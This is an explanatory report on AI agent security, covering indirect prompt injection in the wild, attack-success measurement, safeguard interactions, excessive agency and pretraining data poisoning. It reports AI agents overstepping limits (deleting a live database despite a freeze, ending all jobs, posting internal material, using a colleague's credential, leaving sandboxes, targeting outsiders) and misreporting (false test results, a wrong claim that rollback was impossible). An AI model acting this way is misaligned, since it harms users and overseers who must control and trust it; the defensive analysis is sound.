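All the cases above were demonstrations by researchers or vendors. Evidence of real attempts grew during 2026, beginning with a Google study published in April. The company's security researchers searched an archive of public web pages for known patterns of prompt injection, then used the Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives. The archive covers two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. SecurityWeek reports that the injections included harmless pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, efforts to influence search results, helpful guidance for agents, and some malicious attacks.

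Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's report of a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. Some pages tried to make an agent delete all the files on its user's computer, though Google thought this unlikely to work. Most appeared to come from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking and did not use the more advanced methods in published research. The study probably undercounts skilled attackers because it searched for known patterns. It also left out social media and could not cover private email, the channel used in most of the demonstrations above.

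By the summer, attackers had built websites to make money from agents. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports on two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. One used a fake documentation page with instructions for programming agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency, a sum small enough that some users might let an agent spend it without asking. The other promoted a counterfeit version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. When Zscaler tested the attacks in its own sandbox, four of 26 models made the payment. Two models accepted the counterfeit DeBank as genuine, but neither did when Zscaler also gave them the real site for comparison.

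In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to use against agents. On 7 October, the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign aimed at both people and their assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the messages carried an attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for the AI. If the person overlooked the email, the assistant might describe it as urgent in its summary. This works even if the assistant has no tools, because the employee opens the attachment. Barracuda also described an invoice with hidden text instructing an assistant to add a false request to change a supplier's payment details.

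Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino's two articles identify no one who lost money or data to these attacks. The public evidence shows that criminals are trying indirect prompt injection, but it shows much less about how often they succeed.

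## How often do these attacks succeed against current models?

Nobody has published the share of real attacks that succeed, so estimates come from tests in which researchers attack models. Anthropic describes several in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026. Between 0% and 57% of attempts against the model succeeded, depending on who attacked it, what the agent was doing and which safeguards Anthropic had switched on.

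Fable 5.1's successor came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Attack success rates can change a great deal from one version to the next. In browser tests that Anthropic published in July 2026, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5, the next model in that line, with no added safeguards in either case.

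### Counting successes

A tester sets up several scenarios, such as an agent summarising an inbox that contains a planted email, and attacks each one repeatedly. The success rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed. The success rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts in each of ten scenarios, and ten of the 100 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 10%, but the rate per scenario can range from 10%, if all the successes fall in one scenario, to 100%, if there is one in each.

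Some tests report a third figure, the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

We can check this formula against published results. The first two rows of the table use Anthropic's figures from September and July. The others use figures for an older model from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

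| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Testers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula's prediction is too high in every row. Rounding cannot explain even the smallest gap, because a true rate of 0.35% for Opus 5 would still give a prediction of 5.1%.

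This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. An attacker who has failed ten times is probably facing a hard one, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the average success rate suggests. A very simple model fits the Opus 4.5 figures. If attacks never work in 37% of scenarios and each attempt works 7.5% of the time in the rest, the predicted success rates are 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Other patterns could also fit, but in this one more attempts eventually stop helping because almost all the scenarios left are those where attacks never work.

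The average can also make a weak system look safer than it is. In the simple model, an attacker who made ten attempts against one of the vulnerable cases would succeed 54% of the time, compared with 38% when the formula uses the average. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better still, since the chance of success would rise with each attempt.

### A fixed list of attacks

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, runs public competitions in which people write prompt injections against leading models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* The authors include staff from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and from two government bodies that test AI models, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

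Gray Swan turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. It removed duplicates and kept only attacks that worked against several models, which left 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios by September. The agents in these scenarios write code, use tools or operate a computer through its screen. The attacks are meant to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or make a payment the user did not intend.

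Fable 5.1 did better on this benchmark than any other model in Anthropic's comparison. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. For the best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the chance within 15 attempts was 9.2%, and for most of the others it was between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's failures were mostly in computer use, where the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use.

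The comparison is useful but somewhat uneven. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's safeguards against prompt injection, but tested the other models through their public services, which may have had their own safeguards. Any such safeguards would favour Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all helped create the benchmark, so Anthropic's involvement alone does not easily explain Claude's lead.

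Models that were targets in the competitions tend to score worse, because participants tailored attacks to them. For this reason, Anthropic warned in July that the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro was not directly comparable, and in September it left the targeted models out of its comparison.

Results from different editions are not comparable either. In July, when the benchmark had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts. By September, when its rate was 4.8%, Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks and begun testing Claude models with some of Anthropic's other classifiers running. Competitors' July rates, such as 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, should therefore be compared with the 2.0%. GPT-5.6 also came in two less robust versions, Terra at 30.4% and Luna at 43.9%, so resistance can vary widely within a model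 family.

Any fixed list becomes less informative as models improve. By July, Anthropic had stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had been at or near the top score for several releases.

### Attackers that practise

Anthropic calls reliance on fixed lists of attacks a common pitfall, so it also tests models with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Shade uses search, reinforcement learning (training that rewards success) and ideas from human testers to improve its attacks. Gray Swan trains it against earlier Claude models, then has it attack newer ones in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. For coding agents, Gray Swan trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks.

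The table gives Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1. In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguard is a set of probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, the safeguard is auto mode, which combines those probes with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls.

| Test | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, older Shade attacker | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
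| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use, Shade attacker | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser use, attacks found on an older model | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | No successes in 110 scenarios |

Success rates depend heavily on the kind of attacker. In coding, the fixed benchmark gave an attacker a 0.3% chance of success within 15 attempts, while the stronger Shade attacker succeeded on more than half of its single attempts. The riskiest tasks also differ between the two tests. Computer use was Fable 5.1's weakest area on the benchmark but by far its strongest against Shade, with two successful attacks in 2,800 attempts. Neither test alone is enough to conclude that one kind of agent is safer than another.

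Anthropic regards the strong coding attacker as a stress test and does not expect real attackers to match it. Shade had practised on the same scenarios used in the test. Criminals usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and making 200 attempts would give the target many chances to notice them. These are good reasons to think 56.87% is far above what an ordinary criminal would achieve. But the test was lenient in one respect, because Gray Swan had not retrained the attacker on Fable 5.1.

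The probes help less against a persistent attacker. They cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt by more than three quarters, which matters a lot to someone whose agent visits one hostile web page. But over 200 attempts the attacker still got through in 36 scenarios, only two fewer than without probes. The benefit also varies between models, so a safeguard's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another. On Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, the probes lowered the success rate from 19.47% to 15.76%, a reduction of only a fifth.

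A model's settings can change how often attacks succeed. Many models can write out their reasoning before they act, which Anthropic calls thinking. Gray Swan found that thinking had been on by mistake in earlier tests of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking". In July, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 0.39% for Opus 5 in computer use without thinking. The corrected rate was 3.57%. But thinking does not always help. In July's browser tests, 31.5% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 with thinking and 17.8% without it.

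### How one safeguard weakened another

Fable 5.1's high attack success rates in coding result from a safeguard against misuse. When Anthropic's cyber classifier flags a request that might help with hacking, the request goes to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model that is also worse at resisting prompt injection.

In the test with the stronger Shade attacker, the classifier routed about 64% of requests to the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826, and none of those attacks succeeded. The overall success rate was 56.87%, which suggests that attacks succeeded on about 89% of the requests Opus 4.8 handled (0.5687 / 0.64).

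The older Shade attacker produced the same pattern. Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on those requests succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests, and no attacks on them succeeded. In these tests, a person who chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance to injection would mostly have had the resistance of Opus 4.8.

In July, Anthropic tested its models without this fallback, and Opus 5 had a rate of 0.56% against the older coding attacker. In September, with the fallback on and Opus 4.8 handling 57% of requests, Opus 5's rate was 2.68%. Sonnet 5, which has no such fallback in this test, hardly changed, going from 0.31% to 0.3%, so a general change in the test is unlikely to have caused the rise.

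Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable when it answers requests itself, because the classifier did not choose requests at random and those it passed on may have contained the most effective attacks. Testing Fable 5.1 on all the requests would show whether it is, but Anthropic has not published such a test. Results for its other models are a reason for caution, since the stronger attacker also succeeded directly against Opus 5 and Fable 5, which had overall rates of 90.93% and 86.87%.

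On the Gray Swan benchmark, by contrast, the fallback made practically no difference. About half of Fable 5.1's coding runs went to Opus 4.8, but across all tasks, attacks succeeded in only one of 1,653 runs on the fallback model (0.06%). When Fable 5.1 answered directly, they succeeded in four of 5,471 runs (0.07%). An engineer who had looked only at this benchmark would have concluded that passing requests to Opus 4.8 was safe.

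The browser tests fall in between. Opus 4.8 handled 11% of attempts but accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. Roughly one in six of the attempts it handled succeeded, compared with fewer than one in a hundred when Fable 5.1 answered directly. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

Anthropic argues that an attack on a product with auto mode has to defeat the probes and the tool-call classifier independently. If two layers each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. This calculation fails if the same attacks tend to fool both layers, or if one layer changes the conditions under which another works, as the cyber classifier did by changing which model read the hostile text. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

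With the probes on, Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 12.80% against the stronger attacker, the lowest of the four Claude models tested. The probes offset much of the damage, but there might have been much less to offset without the routing through Opus 4.8.

### Zero successes in the browser

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that no attack on Opus 5 had succeeded in 129 browser environments when auto mode was on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* noted that the success rate was zero only with auto mode. Without added safeguards, the rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5.

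The September tests partly support this optimism. Anthropic used 110 environments, with ten attempts in each, and again no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on. None succeeded against Fable 5.1 or Sonnet 5 either. The only success with safeguards on was against Fable 5, after the cyber classifier had passed the request to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 without safeguards still failed in seven environments, so auto mode evidently stopped attacks that the model did not.

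However, a result of zero does not rule out failures. If attacks could succeed in one in a hundred environments like these, a test of 110 would still show no successes about a third of the time. A bigger problem is that testers first developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then used them on later models. The attacks work on some of those models without safeguards, but the September card does not describe anyone adapting them to auto mode.

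The coding results show how much a better attacker can raise the success rate. In July, Opus 5 looked almost as secure in coding as in the browser, with an attack success rate of 0.56% against the older Shade attacker and 0.18% with probes. In September, the stronger attacker raised these figures to 90.93% and 18.21%. Some of that increase came from the fallback to Opus 4.8. The browser result could still be right, because the coding tests used only the probes, without the tool-call classifier that auto mode adds. But until someone has tried as hard to break auto mode in a browser, it would be unwise to assume that the zero successes there will last.

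Security expert Bruce Schneier wrote on 31 July 2026 that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case" but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases (*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier on Security). The measurements fit his second claim well.

The first half is harder to establish. A reader objected that the paper Schneier linked to is about jailbreaks and does not prove that injection is unavoidable, and that a different model design might separate trusted text from untrusted text. Another commenter, Clive Robinson, argued in reply from communication theory that two parties who share some knowledge can exchange messages that look meaningless to an observer, so no filter on a model's input or output can catch everything. This is a serious problem for filters, but it does not show that a model must obey a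 hidden message it receives, which is what the first reader doubted. Robinson also pointed out that a model's weights stay the same between updates, so an attack that works on the model alone will keep working until the developer changes the model.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders cannot make the same assessment for every company. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published by about the end of May 2026 and found that no two had measured the same thing.

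Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gave separate results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, with and without safeguards. It reported that the model did worse in coding than Opus 4.7. Anthropic had also run a week-long bounty programme in which outsiders attacked Opus 4.8 live. In July, it was still setting up the programme for Opus 5 and had no equivalent results for that model.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave one figure, a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. If the score is the share of attacks that fail, the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, or about eighteenfold. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI did not describe the change as a regression.

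Google said that Gemini 3 resisted prompt injection better than before but published no rate. Its separate safety report covered other kinds of attack. Meta, which released its Llama models for anyone to download, published results for protective software that developers can put around a model. On a public set of 97 tasks, two of its tools together reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. These figures measure the tools and are of little use for predicting how well the models would resist attacks in a particular product.

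A buyer comparing these numbers would probably rank Anthropic last because of its 31.5% browser rate for Opus 4.8. VentureBeat argues that the high figure should count in the company's favour, since it came from a hard test that the other developers had not reported taking. A developer that tests only against known attacks will usually have a better number to advertise, and buyers who don't ask about the test reward it for that.

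Even Anthropic's account has gaps. Its prompt injection results give no false positive rate for the probes or for auto mode, so readers can see how many attacks the safeguards stop but not how much legitimate work they interrupt. It also does not name which earlier Claude models Gray Swan used to train the Shade attacker. If Opus 4.8 was one of them, that would help explain why it did so badly as a fallback.

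VentureBeat's comparison predates GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, so it doesn't show what OpenAI and Google disclose about those models. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 again has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The published rates also apply only to particular products. Anthropic's Cowork application always runs the probes, but VentureBeat reports that a company building its own agent on Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's API would not get the safeguards behind the lower browser rate. VentureBeat advises buyers to ask which rate applies to their use and to treat any kind of task without a published rate as untested. It also recommends that they attack their own agents before deployment, because developers' tests use different instructions, permissions and data.

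## What harm follows when an agent has more access than it needs?

An attack success rate shows how often an attacker takes control of an agent, but the damage depends on what the agent can do. A planted email that makes one assistant write an odd summary could make another empty the mailbox. OWASP calls this weakness excessive agency and ranks it third among the risks in its 2026 edition. The previous edition's entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, applies the term regardless of what makes the model malfunction. A user who asks an assistant to delete old messages from a supplier may lose correspondence they still need because "old" was ambiguous, the model misread a date, or a fraudster trying to hide a fake invoice injected an instruction.

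### Functions, permissions and autonomy

OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes, which often occur together. One is excessive functionality, which means that an agent's tools can do things the task does not require. For example, a developer who wants an assistant to summarise email may install a ready-made connector that can also send and delete messages. OWASP also mentions tools that developers tried, replaced and forgot to disconnect. Some connectors gain functions after installation, as the Dropbox connector did in 2026.

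A tool has excessive permissions when the account it uses allows more than the tool needs. A tool that fetches the current user's documents may log in to the document store with one account that can open everybody's files. Even though the tool only reads, a wrong or manipulated request could show one employee another's salary letter. A tool meant only to look up records may connect to the database through an account that can also change and delete them. If the tool sends a deletion command, the database will carry it out.

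An agent has excessive autonomy when it can take a consequential step without anyone confirming it. OWASP's example is a tool that deletes a user's documents without the user's confirmation. The agent may need both the function and the permission for its job, but without a confirmation step, one bad output can destroy a file. This matters most for steps that nobody can reverse, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of something.

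OWASP illustrates all three causes with a mail assistant that a hostile email manipulates into stealing information. The theft would have been prevented by a connector that can only read mail, a login limited to reading, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message, provided that the user looks at the message first.

The same successful injection can be trivial in one product and disastrous in another, depending on how much the agent can access. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told ReversingLabs that limiting a fooled agent to a single record turns "a breach into a log entry". That is a little optimistic, since that record may be the one the attacker wanted.

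### The confused deputy

The NCSC's David C compares a hijacked model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer rights tricks into acting for them. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 after a case at a commercial computing service. A compiler, which turns source code into software a computer can run, had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to alter that file, though the user didn't, so it overwrote the billing records.

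The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to the file, but nothing checked whose request the compiler was carrying out.

An agent that uses a shared account with broad permissions can fetch a document for an employee who has no right to see it, because that account can open it. OWASP recommends carrying out each action with the identity and permissions of the user who asked for it. The document store then denies the request, just as it would if the employee had tried to open the file directly.

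This repair does not help when the request comes from a stranger's email. The agent is already using the right person's credentials, so the stranger gains whatever authority that person has without stealing a password. The mail server receives a valid key and a well-formed command, so it carries out the command.

Narrower permissions limit what an attacker can gain. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for app builders, attributes the problem mainly to the scope of the actions open to the model, which is "too broad and poorly controlled". A person's own account usually gives far more access than any single task requires. For example, an assistant using someone's login to summarize this morning's email can also read ten years of their correspondence.

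Inherited credentials also make it harder to find out what happened. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) reports that many agents inherit credentials from a person or a system, which leaves gaps in attribution that attackers can exploit. If a hijacked agent forwards a month of messages, the mail server's log may record only that the user forwarded them. Giving the agent its own identity would make the log clearer, but the agent could still become a confused deputy as long as it could open the user's mailbox. Some organisations cannot begin to trim access because they run agents that their IT and security staff do not know about.

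### When other software trusts the model's output

A model can do damage without any tools if the program that receives its text treats the text as safe. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers software that passes a model's output to another component without checking it. Anyone who can influence the model's input can influence its output, so OWASP compares this to giving users "indirect access to additional functionality". Security engineers have known about the resulting exploits for decades.

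If a website inserts a chatbot's answer directly into a page and the answer contains program code, the visitor's browser may run the code. This is called cross-site scripting, and it can let an attacker act on the site as the logged-in visitor. The usual fix is to encode the answer so that the browser displays the code as text. If software instead runs the model's output as a command to the operating system, an attacker who controls the output may then control the machine.

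Checking only the form of a model's output may not be enough to protect a database. When a model supplies only a value, such as a customer's name, a parameterised query keeps that value from becoming a command. But some products let people ask questions in plain English and have the model write the whole query. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user of such a product asks for a query that deletes every table, and the software runs it. Because the whole query is a valid command, encoding it or separating values from commands would not stop it. The system has to check whether this user may delete tables, and a database account without that permission would block the query.

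Improper output handling and excessive agency overlap in practice. OWASP attributes the first to a lack of scrutiny and the second to too much power, but the deleted tables in this scenario involve both. For output, OWASP generally advises treating the model like any other user and never trusting what it sends to a program without validating it.

In 2026, OWASP widened its entry on improper output handling but moved it down to tenth place because the risks above it had become more urgent. Invicti reports that the entry now covers terminals and programming tools that act on control codes hidden in a model's text. Agents may also have changed how people classify cases. When an agent runs a destructive command, an observer is likely to notice the agent's powers before the missing check on its output.

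### Replit's deleted database

The best-known accident of this kind involved no attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Replit lets people create software by describing it. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

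The agent then wrote that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Earlier in the project, Lemkin said, the agent had filled a database with invented people and reported false test results.

The incident shows two of OWASP's causes: the agent had permission to alter live data while it was still developing the application, and it could run a destructive command without anyone's approval. The freeze existed only as text in the agent's context, so it could influence the model but could not stop the command. A published account of the agent's "panic" on finding an apparently empty database came from the agent itself. It is poor evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain an error produces a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct.

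Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also said it would make restoring from backups easier and add a mode that lets users plan with the agent without letting it change their code. The separation is the most important of these changes because it works even if the next agent ignores the same instruction.

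### Destructive actions at Anthropic

Anthropic's system cards describe similar accidents at the company. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the model's April 2026 card, lists two. When asked to end one evaluation job, the model ended all of them across the system, despite explicit warnings to be careful. In another session, it posted internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes. An account that could end only the user's own job would have contained the first accident. The second was harder to undo because someone may copy a public page before its owner takes it down.

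Larry Maccherone of Lumenize told ReversingLabs that he expects the industry to respond to excessive agency with ever more approval steps. He thinks this will fail because an agent's behaviour differs every time it runs, and would instead invest in noticing failures quickly and correcting their causes. That approach suits failures that people can undo, such as stopped jobs or the loss of a database that has a working backup, but it does much less for a leak, which cannot be undone.

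Anthropic studied destructive behaviour more systematically for the June 2026 card on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with and without certain safeguards against misuse. The company collected real sessions from its staff's use of Claude Code in which a model had, for example, deleted files or altered live databases without adequate authorisation or against explicit constraints. It cut each session off just before the destructive step and let several models continue for up to eight actions, while another model simulated the computer's responses. Earlier experiments had shown that fewer than 2% of runs turned destructive after the eighth action.

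Mythos 5 acted destructively about as often as Mythos Preview and more often than Claude Opus 4.8. Its destructive actions also tended to have wider effects, such as changes to a shared database instead of one person's code, and it went beyond the user's request more often. Anthropic calls this an apparent regression and describes the difference from Opus 4.8 as overeagerness, meaning that the model was trying to finish its assigned task.

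The test can rank models, but it cannot measure how often they destroy things in normal use, because every scenario came from a session that had already gone wrong. Anthropic says such behaviour is rare in absolute terms and that it flags only 1–2% of sessions. At that rate, a company running a thousand sessions a day would have 10 to 20 flagged. Most might be minor, but one could be as serious as the Replit incident.

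The same card describes a simulated audit in which Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to submit a code change, but the environment blocked the normal tool for security reasons. The model found a credential belonging to a colleague of its user, called using it "ethically questionable" in its written reasoning, and submitted the change under the colleague's name. The environment had given the model access to a credential that the task did not require. No outsider tricked the model, so this was not a confused deputy. The example also suggests that better judgement about right and wrong would not be enough on its own, since the model had identified the problem before it went ahead.

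### Outside the sandbox

Developers often run agents in a sandbox so that mistakes stay inside it. Whether they do depends partly on the sandbox and partly on how the agent behaves when it finds a gap. Anthropic tests the agent's behaviour by deliberately weakening a sandbox. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports the results from November 2026:

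| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 crossed the boundary about a thirteenth as often as Mythos 5, released only five months earlier, which shows that developers can change this behaviour substantially between versions. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, notes that the improvement appeared in controlled tests. The tests measured how often a model used an opening that testers had left for it, so the figures are not escape rates for real products, where a sound sandbox might offer no opening.

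The improvement may also not carry over fully to real use. Pogorelec notes that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. And 3.1% is still about one scenario in 32. An operator who leaves a valuable key where an agent can find it is relying on the model to leave it alone every time.

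Real sandboxes have gaps too. According to the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox and read files beyond it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. A more serious case became public in October. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the model, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, targeted people who were not involved in the test. When a maintainer on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, posted a warning, the model replied that the warning was unfair. It could reach the maintainer only because the test environment had a working connection to the outside world.

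## How can training data and outside components be corrupted?

Narrow permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do, but its operator still has to trust the model and the software around it. Developers train models largely on text that strangers published, and companies build agents from downloaded models, packages and add-on tools. An attacker who corrupts one of these can affect every system that uses it.

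### Poisoned documents

A language model learns in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web. In post-training, the developer uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples to teach it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. Outsiders can influence the pretraining data more easily because anyone can publish a web page.

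Poisoned data can shift the views a model generally expresses or plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a rare string of characters, an ordinary phrase or a whole subject.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so the attacker would need more poisoned text for each new generation, eventually an impractical amount. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested this assumption. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

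The researchers trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Anthropic says the researchers chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, whereas other backdoors, such as those that produce insecure code, usually need further training before anyone can test them reliably.

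The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Smaller experiments gave similar results for a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, and for one planted during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) that made the model comply with harmful requests.

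A likely explanation is that clean documents never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to teach the model to ignore it. By contrast, damage to general quality grew with the poisoned share of the data in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), which measured how well poisoned models predicted clean text.

### Does the result extend to dangerous behaviour?

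Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, though they found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They also left open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. Anthropic adds that nobody knows how far the pattern holds for larger models.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), which shares two authors with the 2025 study, answers part of this. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. In one version, the trigger was text that could occur naturally on the target's machine, so the attacker would not have to send the machine anything.

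When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the malicious command in 50.9% of single attempts. Given 32 attempts, it ran the command at least once in 92.7% of test cases, compared with only 13.1% for the smallest model, so the backdoor became stronger as models grew. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model's figure was 10.5%. Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor in either case.

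But poisoning 0.1% of the training data took around 500,000 documents, judging by the study's smaller runs. When Hu and colleagues used only 250 documents, the attack success rate was zero in all five runs. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once in 1.4% of test cases. The 2025 study is therefore not evidence that 250 web pages can take over a modern agent.

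These runs do not show whether the number of documents or their share of the data matters more for this kind of backdoor. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from one training run, and results varied widely even between repeated runs of the same experiment.

Post-training works better against some other kinds of poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models to favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose, also 0.1%, their largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points. After clean post-training, only 2.6 points remained, and larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones. This is the opposite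 of what Hu and colleagues found. Ordinary conversations may overwrite a general preference but not a backdoor, because they do not contain the backdoor's trigger. The two studies also used different measures and model sizes, which could contribute to the difference.

### Getting poison into the training set

Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting their text into the training set at all, rather than the number of documents they need. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

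Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that text outsiders add to other people's web pages, such as reader comments, would reach a training set. They planted text in stored copies of pages and ran the copies through the tools used to build an open training set. The chance of success for a randomly chosen page was 0.13%, mainly because only 3.4% of pages had a comment section that the researchers could detect. Text that got onto a page had about a 4% chance of reaching the training set. They estimated that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final data, and they consider this feasible.

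The filters in this test are designed to discard low-quality text rather than detect poison, and they removed most pages whether or not they were poisoned. About 5.5% of the poisoned pages that reached the filters survived, compared with 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments. Large developers may collect and filter data differently, so their rates could be higher or lower.

### Why testing rarely finds a backdoor

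A tester who doesn't know the trigger will almost never type it by accident. The models that Hu and colleagues trained have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, which allows about 3.5 quadrillion three-token sequences. Standard benchmarks don't reveal the poisoning either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, and the clean one scored 58.3%.

Backdoors are also hard to define. Every model has many harmless behaviours that are triggered by particular phrases, such as answering in Spanish when asked to. A search for any unusual response to any phrase would produce many false positives, so a tester needs some idea of which behaviour would be harmful.

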